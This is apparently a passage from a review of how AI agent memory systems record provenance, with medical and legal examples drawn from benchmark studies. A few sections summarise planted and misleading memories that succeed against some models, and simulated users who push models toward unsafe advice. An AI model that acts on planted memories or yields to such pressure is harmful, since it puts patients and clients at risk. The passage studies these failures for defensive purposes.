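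Confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to truth. During idle maintenance, ElephantBroker adds up to 0.3 to a fact's confidence, depending on how often the agent used the fact when it appeared. If the assistant bases several pain plans on a misreading of Maria's notes, the misreading's confidence score can rise. A fact the agent never recalls loses confidence. At the basic rate of 5% a day, a fact that started at 1.0 would fall below 0.1 in about 45 days, and the system would archive it. Neither formula includes verification status.

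The software tests confirm that when two facts have equal confidence, the one with the higher status ranks first. Lupascu and Lupascu describe seven scripted scenarios for testing the whole system but give no scores for them. There is no evidence yet that this ranking improves an agent's answers.

### Leaving out unsupported notes

A filter is stricter than a ranking because a note that fails it never reaches the prompt. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtering system called MEMIR. It is based on source monitoring, which in psychology means distinguishing what one observed from what one inferred or imagined.

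MEMIR separates three kinds of record:

- Evidence consists of word-for-word passages from the conversation.
- Cues are names, dates and topics that help a search find the right passage.
- Claims are statements that a language model writes from the evidence, such as "takes warfarin".

Only claims count as facts. Each cue or claim $x$ must link to at least one passage in the set of stored passages $S$:

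$$\varnothing \neq \text{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

Here $\text{sup}(x)$ is the set of passages that support $x$. When a question arrives, MEMIR searches all three kinds of record. If a passage or cue matches, the software passes the match on to any claims linked to it, or discards it if no claims are linked. A language model then selects up to six or ten claims, depending on the benchmark. The answering model receives each claim with its passages and dates, and an instruction to reply "insufficient evidence" if this material doesn't answer the question.

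As with Agent Zero's citations, a linked passage may not support the claim, and what it says may not have been checked. The user's hesitant January remark would count as support for "takes warfarin". But the passage comes with the claim, so the answering model can at least detect the doubt, which it couldn't do with Mem0's record of Alice's promotion.

Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each and 400 questions in ten categories. MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for SimpleMem, the best of five other systems. On questions that the conversation didn't answer, MEMIR scored 37.5 and the next-best system, NEMORI, scored 25.0. If the categories are the same size, MEMIR correctly refused to answer 15 of these 40 questions and failed on 25, while NEMORI correctly refused 10.

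Refusing to answer also depends heavily on the model. MEMIR scored 40.0 on those questions with GPT-4.1 but 10.0 with GLM-4 9B, a small open model. The model that wrote the claims also changed between the two tests, so the answering model may not explain the whole gap. Still, the filter doesn't ensure that a weak model will refuse to answer when it lacks evidence.

On LoCoMo, MEMIR had the best judged accuracy on single-hop, temporal and open-domain questions. On multi-hop questions, it scored 70.2%, behind four other systems, including NEMORI at 74.8%. Jin and colleagues explain that MEMIR organizes the evidence but leaves the answering model to reason across several claims.

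A system could go further and leave out every unverified note, but this would sometimes be dangerous. If the assistant never saw the January remark about warfarin, it might recommend ibuprofen. Ignoring an unverified note about Alice's promotion would only delay her access to a file. A sensible rule would let the assistant use an unverified note to ask a question or give a warning, but not to grant a permission or rule out a danger.

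### Returning to the original text

Some memory systems answer most questions from short notes and consult the original conversation when the notes aren't enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Lossy to Verified* that systems need the original because they have to shorten their records before the questions are known. If a system reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", for example, it can't determine from the notes alone whether a snack is safe.

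The TierMem system stores the conversation in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes summaries that link to those pages. For each question, it first retrieves summaries, and a small model called a router decides whether they contain enough evidence. If they do, TierMem answers from them. Otherwise, it reads the linked pages first, then searches the rest of the log if necessary, in up to three rounds.

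To train the router, Zhu and colleagues had the system answer each training question once from summaries and once from the original text. The right decision was to answer from the summaries if that answer was correct and complete, and to return to the original text if only the text gave the right answer. Further training rewarded correct answers and penalized reading pages, with an extra penalty when the summaries would have been enough.

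They compared this router with versions that always used summaries or always used the original text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers in all three.

| Benchmark | What TierMem reads | Correct | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| LoCoMo | Whichever the router chooses | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| LoCoMo | Original text | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |
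| LongMemEval | Summaries only | 67.8% | 380 | 5.4 |
| LongMemEval | Whichever the router chooses | 75.2% | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| LongMemEval | Original text | 80.8% | 7,298 | 13.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the router saves 54% of input tokens on LoCoMo compared with always using the original text. Counting the tokens the router itself reads reduces the saving to 46%. The trade-off is less attractive on LongMemEval, where the saving is 33% and accuracy falls by 5.6 points.

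The router's mistakes are a bigger concern in high-stakes work. On LoCoMo, it returned to the original text for only 72% of the questions that needed it. It often accepted summaries that shared keywords with the question but lacked the exact detail. For example, a question about a snack could easily match "dietary preferences". For allergies and medicines, fixed code that requires the original text every time would be safer. Using the original text every time took about ten seconds longer per question on LoCoMo.

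The links from summaries to pages helped only a little. TierMem answered 85.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly with the links and 83.6% without them, when it searched the whole log by keyword instead. Most of the improvement over summaries alone therefore came from keeping the original text.

TierMem can also save what it finds in the original text as new summaries. Over three passes through the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions, the number it answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,245. Average token use fell by 39%, and accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.5%. Real users don't usually repeat all their questions, so the saving would probably be smaller for them.

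In Agent Zero Memory, the agents that search the three stores can open the original text when they need more detail. Before any search, a small model checks whether the message needs memory, so a simple request for a poem doesn't trigger one.

With GPT-5.5, Agent Zero answered 95.6% of LongMemEval questions correctly, at a cost of about 3.5 cents and a typical time of 16 seconds per question. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it scored 92.2% for less than 0.2 cents. Zhu and Wu conclude that the memory matters more than the model, since all eight models they compared scored within 3.4 points of each other. Their LoCoMo results weaken that conclusion, because accuracy there ranged from 81.1% with GPT-5.4 mini to 93.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. (GPT-5.4 mini wasn't among the eight models in the LongMemEval comparison.)

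These scores don't show whether the rule of citing only opened items works. Zhu and Wu didn't test the system without the rule, and they don't report separate results for questions the system should have declined to answer. Their system leads the next-best one on LongMemEval by less than a point, about four questions out of 500, and the other systems' scores come from different test setups.

### Showing the labels to the model

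The simplest option is to put the source or status beside each note and let the model judge the note. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a talk for an October 2026 conference, Argha reports a result from Arcade.dev, which makes tools for AI agents. A warning that another agent had written the stored text, and that the text might be out of date, cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

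The talk's summary omits the models, the number of trials and the kind of contamination, so the figures are hard to generalize. They do show that a warning can help a lot and still fail a third of the time. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (August 2026) calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". Argha's design also stores a digital fingerprint of the files a note refers to. Software can later compare fingerprints to detect changes to those files, without relying on the model's judgment.

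*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) provides a clearer test, comparing visible labels with software-enforced rules on six models. With labels alone, planted memories succeeded 0–1% of the time on four models, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but 15% of the time on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on a Llama model. Models usually ignored the label when the store had no trusted entry to use instead, sometimes because merging had destroyed that entry.

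With enforcement, planted memories never succeeded on five of the six models. For the models that already followed labels, enforcement changed the success rate by at most about one percentage point. Enforcement is still useful for these models because a developer may not know whether a model follows labels, and an update can change how it behaves.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) compared labels with filtering in a small pilot. One small model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly when given clean notes with source labels. When the researchers added five contradictory summaries, also labelled, it answered 32 correctly. When software kept the summaries out of the prompt, the score necessarily stayed at 45 because the prompt was the same as in the first test. The model was also unreliable in other ways, often changing its judgment when the researchers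 swapped the order of the answers.

### Which labels models notice

Models respond more to a note's stated status than to the reliability of its source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested small models by varying a stale note's label, date, source and position. Removing the label made models of every size tested rely more on the stale note. Attributing the note to an official source made little difference, but giving it a newer date did the most damage on the largest ones.

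*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether reliable sources influenced models more than unreliable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, the correlation between a source's reliability and its influence was below 0.04, even when the prompt stated that the model had searched the web and verified the source's claims. Software that has a source recorded as unreliable should therefore state this explicitly to the model, since the source's name alone may have little effect.

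Even an explicit statement can fail. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a prediction from a source of stated reliability. If the source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its prediction should multiply the odds of that answer by

$$\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25% reliability, this equals 1, so the prediction should have no effect. At 0%, it equals 0, so the model should rule out the predicted answer. Both models instead moved substantially toward it in both cases.

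Hearsay wording has mixed effects too. When *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) changed "learned" to "someone said" in new information, models changed their estimates less, as they should, but more of the changes went in the wrong direction. The paper also cites a finding by Schuster and colleagues that models prefer institutional sources until a less credible source repeats its claim several times. An agent could create this kind of repetition itself by saving the same misreading of Maria's notes three times.

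Models can also rely too heavily on a label. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers added a note to trivia questions that models had answered correctly, saying that a "verified source" gave a different, wrong answer. This changed 45–88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models. A "verified" label on a swapped blood sample could therefore make the mistake worse, because the model may follow the label even when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

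### What still depends on the model

Software can apply a rule without relying on the answering model to cooperate, but each method still leaves some decisions to a model or a person:

| Use of provenance | What fixed code does | What a model or person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Multiplies scores and sorts notes | How confident to be in each fact, and how to use the notes |
| Filtering | Drops matches with no supported claim | What each claim says, and when evidence is insufficient |
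| Returning to the original text | Keeps the log and follows links | Whether a summary is enough, and what the original means |
| Showing labels | Puts the label in the prompt | Whether to act on the label |
| Enforcing a rule on actions | Holds an action that relies on an untrusted note | Whether to approve it |

Of these methods, showing labels depends most on the answering model. Ranking and filtering depend on it less because the software decides what the model reads. Code can also change the note itself. Tether, for example, replaces "passed" with "not established" so the model doesn't have to follow hidden links between facts.

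All of these methods depend on the verification status being correct. ElephantBroker sets it by the strongest type of evidence attached to a claim. If someone attaches a tool result that doesn't support the claim, the claim can still get the 0.9 multiplier. The software would then rank the wrong claim higher even though it followed its rule correctly.

For consequential actions, the safest combination is to let the model read an unverified note with its label and original wording, and have software block the action until someone confirms the fact. The protection still depends on that person's judgment. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, enforcement stopped every planted memory on all six models only when the user never approved a bad request. A busy nurse who approves every request would remove most of the protection.

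## Medical assistants

A flat list is a poor fit for a patient's history because medical facts go out of date in different ways. Suppose a woman with diabetes talks to a health assistant for a year. In March her doctor raises her metformin dose, so the old dose is no longer current, though it is still the right answer to a question about February. Her May blood sugar reading doesn't replace the April one, because each is true of its own date. In June she asks about her father's blood pressure pills, which have nothing to do with her treatment. The penicillin allergy she mentioned in the first week has to limit every later prescription, whatever the illness.

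An assistant can easily lose an allergy mentioned in passing. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that run on the user's own device and save space by discarding part of the KV cache, the model's internal record of the text it has read. In 100 synthetic conversations, the model recalled facts such as a drug allergy 97% of the time with the whole cache, but at most 1% of the time after any of five standard methods had cut the cache to a fifth of its size.

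The methods had to select what to discard before receiving the question. When they received the question first, the best two kept recall above 80%. The failures were mostly harmless, since in 99% of them the assistant asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one. The researchers recommend keeping such facts in a separate store.

### A simulated year of consultations

In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such stores work for patients. Several of them work at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the health assistant Ant Afu. The team used de-identified cases to create 20 fictional patients with chronic diseases, each with about 100 consultations over a simulated year. Language models played the patient and the doctor, and 13 licensed doctors checked the medical histories, questions and answers.

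Early in each history, the researchers planted facts that later answers had to take into account, such as an allergy or a tight budget. One patient with an insulin pump is allergic to a sulfonamide, and a later question is about glimepiride, a diabetes drug from a related chemical family. A good answer recalls the allergy and considers whether it matters for this particular drug, rather than automatically ruling out the whole family.

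Each system received the consultations in order. After every ten, it answered questions using only what it had stored, for a total of 1,939 questions. A harder version added about 200 conversations per patient on general health topics or relatives' illnesses. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for every system, and the table shows the percentage that were correct.

| System | Latest state | Personal advice | Average | Average with extra conversations |
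|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 76.6 | 43.6 | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| Letta | 68.5 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 41.6 |
| MemOS | 66.0 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| A-MEM | 52.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| Vector store | 55.0 | 29.0 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 | 53.5 | 31.0 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 31.0 | 25.4 | 33.7 | 29.0 |
| GraphRAG | 46.4 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 32.0 |

(The transcript row doesn't show what a model could do with the whole record. Its window was 128,000 tokens, while the paper's totals work out to about a million tokens per patient.)

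The general graph systems, HippoRAG-v2 and GraphRAG, did worse than a plain vector store, as graph systems did in several of the general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues think the usual ways of building a graph work poorly on medical notes, which overlap heavily and may differ only in a date or a dose.

The vector store also did surprisingly well in the harder version, losing just over a point on average and scoring within a point of Letta, the best system. Letta's clear advantage was in personal advice, where it scored 49.5% with the extra conversations, compared with 24.0% for the vector store. Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, keeps a block of important facts in every prompt, so an allergy stored there is available even when the question doesn't resemble it.

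Wang and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. They examined failures from Letta, MemOS and A-MEM and estimated the causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The search didn't return the needed fact | About 40% |
| The system used an older version of a fact | About 20% |
| The answer ignored something specific to the patient | About 18% |
| The model had the evidence but reasoned badly | About 12% |
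| The answer left out a causal step | About 10% |

Better search alone wouldn't fix everything. MemRL, another system in the test, retrieved 55% of the facts the questions required, while Letta retrieved only 28%. Letta still gave more correct answers, probably because it can use its most important facts without searching for them.

Depending on the system, 60% to 92% of the wrong answers were also confident, meaning that the system gave a definite answer instead of reporting that the evidence was missing. A patient can respond to "I don't have a record of your allergies" by listing them, but has no reason to question a confident recommendation.

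### Letta's 87 safety questions

Wang and colleagues also picked out 87 questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous, covering five of the patients, and counted how many Letta got right.

| Type of risk | Correct | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a personal constraint | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Recommending the wrong medicine | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Missing a contraindication | 8 of 12 | 67% |
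| Delaying an emergency response | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| Unsafe use of an over-the-counter medicine | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Adjusting a dose wrongly | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| All questions | 60 of 87 | 69% |

The categories are too small to rank, since one more correct answer about personal constraints would raise the rate for that category by eight points. But the best memory system in the study got 27 of 87 answers wrong, which is a poor result even though the patients are fictional.

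The researchers put these questions only to Letta with its memory enabled, so the 69% doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from memory or whether a simpler store would have caused more.

### Whose medicine is it?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGraph*, looked more closely at why memory systems fail on this benchmark. They took 150 wrong answers, 30 from each of five systems, and read the evidence that the answering model had received. In 24 cases, the evidence gave only an outdated state or left the current one unclear. In 18, it lacked a safety fact that the answer needed. In 108, it included health facts about somebody other than the patient. (Some answers had more than one of these problems.)

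In one case, a patient with diabetes asks whether their medicine is causing their afternoon tiredness, and whether to stop taking it. The patient shouldn't stop, because the tiredness began before they started the diabetes drugs. But three of the five notes MemOS retrieves are about the blood pressure of the patient's father. According to one, he could pause the drug indapamide for a day if his pressure fell and he felt dizzy. The assistant then discusses the father's medicines instead of the patient's.

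The figure of 108 probably overstates how often this happens in practice. Two thirds of the conversations in the harder version of the benchmark aren't about the patient, and a fact about a relative can appear in the evidence without causing the mistake. Still, a note such as "takes indapamide" is dangerous in any store that doesn't record who takes it.

Zhang and colleagues built MedGraph to record this. After each conversation, a language model extracts short, dated facts and names the person each one describes, who may not be the person speaking. If the patient says, "My father takes indapamide," the fact belongs to the father. MedGraph searches only the patient's own facts when the patient asks a question. It also links successive records about the same person and the same drug, diagnosis or measurement, much like the supersession links described earlier, but treats different kinds of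 fact differently:

| Kind of fact | When a new record arrives | What counts as current |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine or diagnosis | The old record stays, with an end date | The record stored last |
| Test result or vital sign | All the readings stay | The reading with the latest date |
| Allergy, contraindication or drug interaction | The new fact joins the list | Every fact on the list |

Every prompt includes the safety facts as part of a patient profile, whatever the question. This short list of allergies and medicines would have solved the problem in the warfarin example.

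One test question shows why the dates and the list matter. A patient asked whether to take a painkiller again for a sore knee. The memory system LightMem retrieved one note that the patient had used ibuprofen for a year and another that the doctor had told the patient to stop, but nothing showed which was current. The assistant using LightMem said that a single 200 mg dose was acceptable. MedGraph's profile listed two of the patient's medicines and a warning that ibuprofen could harm the kidneys when combined with them, and the assistant using MedGraph advised against taking it.

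Across 967 questions about ten patients, MedGraph averaged 51.9%, 10.5 points more than the best of the five other systems. With an open Qwen model in place of the GPT models, it led by 10.4 points. The second-best system both times was a plain vector store. The table shows the results of removing one part at a time.

| System | Average score | Questions with another person's health facts in the evidence | Needed safety fact missing | Score on safety questions |
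|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGraph | 51.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| Without the filter by person | 49.6% | 57.8% | 1.1% | 57.1% |
| Without the patient profile | 49.3% | 0.1% | 49.4% | 56.0% |
| Vector store | 41.4% | 22.8% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Mem0 | 40.3% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 44.9% |

The filter and the profile work as Zhang and colleagues intended, but each adds only two or three points to the average score. Turning long conversations into short, dated facts helps more. A keyword search with no links or profile scored 33.0% on the raw conversations and 43.6% on MedGraph's extracted facts.

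The last column is more worrying because, with MedGraph, the model still got about four in ten of the safety questions wrong, even though the needed safety fact was almost always in its prompt. The prompt has to include the allergy, but the model also has to apply that information correctly.

MedGraph also has gaps. It links medicines in the order they were stored, so an old prescription that is reported late becomes the current one. It never removes safety facts from its list, so an allergy that a specialist has ruled out will keep limiting the patient's treatment. The researchers also tested MedGraph on the same benchmark they had used to study failures, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

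### Tests on real hospital records

All the results so far come from invented patients. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) is closer to practice because its synthetic conversations are based on the de-identified hospital records of 100 real patients. GPT-5.1 answered 88% of answerable questions correctly when the evidence came from one hospital stay, but only 40% when it came from several. The model had the whole history in its context window, so these errors weren't failures of retrieval. Adding an outside memory improved overall scores, but more elaborate memory structures didn't reliably improve answers.

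Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked directly from real records in *MedCache*. Their benchmark, LEMMA-Bench, has 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 de-identified patients with 1,152 hospital admissions between them. The average record covers nearly six years. Human experts wrote the questions, and the researchers removed any that a model could guess without the record.

One question is about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The right answer is 38.6 seconds. Mem0, Zep and a model reading the raw record all gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. A doctor who relied on that result might think the patient was at high risk of bleeding and hold back a drug the patient needed.

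Chan and colleagues sorted each system's errors into outdated evidence, missed evidence and fabrication. Outdated evidence was the largest group for every system they analyzed except MemGPT.

| System | Correct answers | Share of errors from outdated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalAgents | 91.5% | 57% |
| Zep | 73.1% | 72% |
| Raw record | 70.5% | 55% |
| MemGPT | 61.1% | 41% |
| Plain retrieval | 48.9% | 54% |
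| Mem0 | 38.1% | 60% |

Zep, a graph memory, was the best of the single-agent systems, so graph memories don't always do worse on medical questions. It scored about 88% on both finding facts and following them over time, but only 41% on questions that involved several medical specialties. ClinicalAgents, which uses several cooperating agents, was far more accurate than Zep but processed about eight times as much text per question.

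MedCache, Chan and colleagues' own system, stores each fact's value and unit, when the event happened, when the result became available, how long it counts as valid and which record it came from. It files each fact under one or more medical specialties. Potassium, for example, goes under both kidney and heart medicine. A small classifier selects which specialties to consult for each question.

MedCache answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. It got only about four more right than ClinicalAgents, too few to show that it is more accurate, but it read less than a third as much text. When the researchers reran MedCache without the validity checks, its overall score fell from 92% to 84%, and its score on questions that combine evidence from different dates fell from 93.5% to 71.7%. This is good evidence for storing dates and using them. The researchers didn't test the source identifiers separately,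 so the results don't show whether those improved the answers.

A further test supports MedGraph's emphasis on tracking which patient each fact belongs to. Chan and colleagues took two other sets of questions about medical notes and mixed in other patients' documents. A model that read everything fell from 75% to 57% on one set and from 82% to 25% on the other. Filtering the documents by patient, with no other changes, brought the scores back to 74% and 82%. The extra documents hardly affected MedCache, but it scored only 64% and 44%. When a patient's notes fit in the context window, reading all of them may therefore work better than any memory system, provided other patients' notes are filtered out.

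### True memories that lead to bad advice

An assistant's memory of a patient can also mislead it when the memory is current and about the right person. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 ways that stored experience can push a model toward unsafe advice, seven of them in health care.

In one example, a user says that ibuprofen has always stopped their migraines, adds that they have just started warfarin, and asks whether they can keep taking ibuprofen. The assistant replies that they can take it with food to protect the stomach. The assistant gives too much weight to a record of past success that predates the warfarin. Retrieval isn't the problem, because the user mentions warfarin in the question.

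In other examples, the assistant also treats something that was fine for another person or at another time as a general rule. A man wants to copy his uncle, who skips his blood pressure tablets at weekends. A woman in early pregnancy asks about the sleeping pill she used to take. Someone with a family history of colon cancer had a clear test five years ago and wants to know when to have the next one.

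To test this, Xie and colleagues gave models a mixture of accurate and subtly misleading memories and asked 108 questions across seven fields. A second model judged whether each answer was unsafe. These are the rates for the first round of questions:

| Model | No memory | With misleading memories | With tools to search the web and correct memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 67% | 19% |
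| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 85% | 66% |

Telling the models to be careful with retrieved content helped less than the tools did, cutting Gemini's rate only to 46%. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, Gemini's rate rose to 80% by the third round, compared with 55% without that feedback.

The researchers wrote the memories to mislead, so these rates measure how easily the models can be misled, not how often this happens to patients. The rates also combine health with fields such as finance and road traffic, and newer models may do better. Still, the examples suggest that a memory such as "Ibuprofen works for migraines" is safer when stored with the fact that the user wasn't taking warfarin at the time.

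### What hospitals already do

Hospitals had most of these problems long before they had AI agents. One of their main defenses is medication reconciliation. When a patient enters or leaves hospital, a nurse, doctor or pharmacist compares the list on file with what the patient actually takes and resolves the differences. They check sources such as the patient, the pill boxes and the pharmacy. Checking against a second source also worked very well in Kwon's test, where that source was the staff directory. An agent that builds its medication list from conversation alone has no second source to check it against.

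It is harder to show that reconciliation prevents harm. *Impact of medication reconciliation for improving transitions of care* (Redmond, Grimes and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane systematic review, covered 25 randomized trials. Patients whose medicines were reconciled were about half as likely to have a discrepancy in their medication list. But the reviewers had very little confidence in that result, and they couldn't tell whether reconciliation reduced harm from drugs. Almost all the trials tested a pharmacist's work, so they provide even less evidence about better software records.

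When people copy old notes in hospital records without checking them, a mistake can also spread, as Maria's misread ibuprofen note did. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined about 104 million notes from one US health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier notes.

The evidence that copying causes harm is again weaker than the evidence that it happens. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors. Doctors had pasted earlier notes into the record of the visit in about 7% of cases, and copying mistakes contributed to the error in roughly a third of those. That is a small share of the 190 errors, but a reviewer can easily miss a copied mistake if the record doesn't show where the text came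 from.

Health software already has a standard way to record provenance. FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging medical records, includes a record type called Provenance, which draws on the W3C vocabulary. A Provenance record points to an entry, such as a prescription, and ideally to one exact version of it. It shows who or what was responsible, on whose behalf they acted and when they recorded it. It can also list the earlier records the entry drew on, indicate whether the entry quotes or revises them, and include a digital signature.

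FHIR also handles two of the problems MedGraph was built to address. Relatives' illnesses go into a separate family history record, so a father's diagnosis doesn't end up among the patient's own. An allergy has a verification status, such as unconfirmed, confirmed, refuted or entered in error. A clinic can therefore mark an allergy as ruled out without erasing the history, which MedGraph can't do.

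An assistant that works inside a hospital should use these fields where they exist instead of having a language model infer them from conversation. But many systems leave them empty, and a correctly completed Provenance record can still describe a mislabelled blood sample. No published trial appears to have tested whether FHIR Provenance reduces harm to patients, but it is still worth keeping because it helps people trace and correct errors.

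### Assistants already in use

Ant Afu is probably the largest health assistant with a long-term memory. Wang and colleagues write in one place that it has tens of millions of active users and in another that it has more than four million a month. They also report that missed facts and irrelevant retrievals "occur frequently" in their deployments, and that the system becomes less stable as memories build up. Their report is the most direct evidence that the laboratory failures also happen in practice, but they give no rates and don't say whether any patient was harmed.

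OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users in January 2026, with a link to medical records in the United States (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*). Schmitter, writing for the technology site Built In, lists its long-term memory as one reason users might treat it as a substitute for a doctor. In the first independent evaluation, the tool failed to direct people to medical help in more than half of emergency cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) adds that its safeguards for suicidal users were also unreliable. These serious failures concern the model's judgment about the case in front of it, not its memory of earlier conversations.

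An entry in the OECD's incident database, *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), describes inaccurate and inconsistent interpretations of users' data, but doesn't trace them to anything the assistant had stored.

The best evidence from real patients' questions comes from *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes Healink, a system for answering questions after a clinic visit. Healink checks what it writes about medicines against the patient's prescription record, rather than relying on the model's memory of what the patient takes. The test used 400 past questions from patients in China. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 by how much of the doctor's original reply it covered. Healink scored 7.33 with the prescription check and 0.61 lower without it. The underlying model alone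 scored 5.87.

In a further 85 cases, 16 doctors rated replies without knowing who had written them. The best version of Healink averaged 4.93 out of 6 points for accuracy and completeness, and the original doctors' replies averaged 4.33. Most of the difference was in completeness, which isn't surprising, because those doctors were answering 40 to 60 such questions per shift.

This shows that Healink can write good replies to real questions, but it provides little evidence about long-term memory. Each of the 400 questions came from the first exchange of a follow-up, so there was little earlier conversation to remember. The blinded comparison also didn't include a version of Healink without its memory. It was retrospective, so no patient acted on Healink's advice and nobody measured whether it made anyone healthier or safer.

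As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a patient harmed by something a health assistant had stored or forgotten. That is only mildly reassuring. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, an incident report will probably describe the bad advice and the bleeding. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a memory failure caused the advice unless the company logged what the assistant retrieved and shares the log.

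## Legal assistants

The two sides in a lawsuit dispute the facts and keep secrets from each other, whereas a patient and a doctor usually want the same facts on file. A court can also change the law during the case. A legal assistant therefore has to store statements that look alike but that a lawyer may use in very different ways.

Suppose a ferry company is suing a US federal agency over an inspection fee, and its law firm's AI assistant has stored six notes. The two Supreme Court cases in this invented example are real.

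| Kind of note | Example | What the assistant may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding precedent | *Loper Bright* (2024): judges must decide for themselves what a law means | Rely on it in federal court |
| Overruled precedent | *Chevron* (1984): judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law | Use it to explain older decisions |
| Allegation | The company says an official waived the fee by phone | Attribute it to the company |
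| Proven fact | The court found that the company paid the fee on 3 May | State it as a fact in this case |
| Lawyer's conjecture | The agency has probably lost its record of the call | Use it to plan questions, and keep it out of filings |
| Another client's secret | A rival ferry company would settle for $40,000 | Nothing |

A flat store would hold all six notes as plain sentences. Labels could separate the first five, since the assistant may need any of them while preparing the case. The rival's figure needs more than a label, because once the model has read the figure, it can influence the advice even if the assistant never repeats it. Software has to exclude that note before the search.

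The labels also change over time and from court to court. An allegation can become an accepted fact if the other side admits it. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its own region but not those elsewhere, so a note marked "binding" also needs to include the region.

### When an overruled case comes back

Suppose the lawyer asks, "Does the judge have to accept the agency's reading of the fee law?" The similarity scores below are invented.

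| Stored note | Similarity to the question | Is the case real? | Is it good law on this point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chevron*: judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law | 0.93 | Yes | No |
| *Loper Bright*: judges must decide for themselves what a law means | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |

The search returns both notes, with *Chevron* first because its wording is closer to the question. Neither note shows that the second case overruled the first. A strong model's training data probably covers this famous pair, but it wouldn't include last month's ruling on ferry fees.

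Checking that the case exists doesn't help, because *Chevron* is a real case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside.

Preferring the newer note is a poor rule for legal memory, even though it would give the right answer here. If a trial judge wrote in 2025 that courts should still follow *Chevron*, a note recording that view would be the newest but still wrong, because a trial judge can't overrule the Supreme Court.

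Deleting *Chevron* would also be a mistake. The lawyer may need it to understand an older judgment, and *Loper Bright* left earlier results in place, including the pollution rule that *Chevron* had upheld. A system like Tether, which withdraws everything that depends on a failed item, would cast doubt on decades of decisions that the Court chose to leave standing.

A supersession link between two cases therefore needs more detail than one between two budgets. It should record which court overruled the case, when, on what point of law, and what happens to decisions that relied on it. With that link in the prompt, the assistant can cite *Loper Bright* and warn the lawyer that *Chevron* no longer supports the agency.

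### Citators and chain of custody

Lawyers were using citators for this problem long before AI. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and shows how they treated it, for example by following, criticizing or overruling it. The best-known citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, are commercial products. KeyCite also warns when a case relies on another that a court has since overruled, even if no court has criticized the first case directly. This is much like following a derivation link, except that the lawyer decides what to do about the warning. For the decisions based on *Chevron*, that works better than automatic withdrawal.

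Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against a benchmark made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. It already offers a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists, and a connector that lets AI assistants look up cases in its database.

Hicks also explains that different mistakes need different checks. A lookup catches an invented case, and a citator catches one that a court has overturned. Only a careful reading shows whether a real case supports the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client can tell whether the argument helps. A single "verified" label is therefore too vague for a legal source. An agent should record each completed check and its date, then repeat the citator check before filing, because a court may have overturned the case since the last check.

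Lawyers keep a chain of custody for evidence, which is a log of who held an item, when they passed it on and why. For digital files, examiners usually also record a hash, a digital fingerprint like the one Argha's design uses to detect changed files.

| Tool | What it records | What an agent could copy | What it can't establish |
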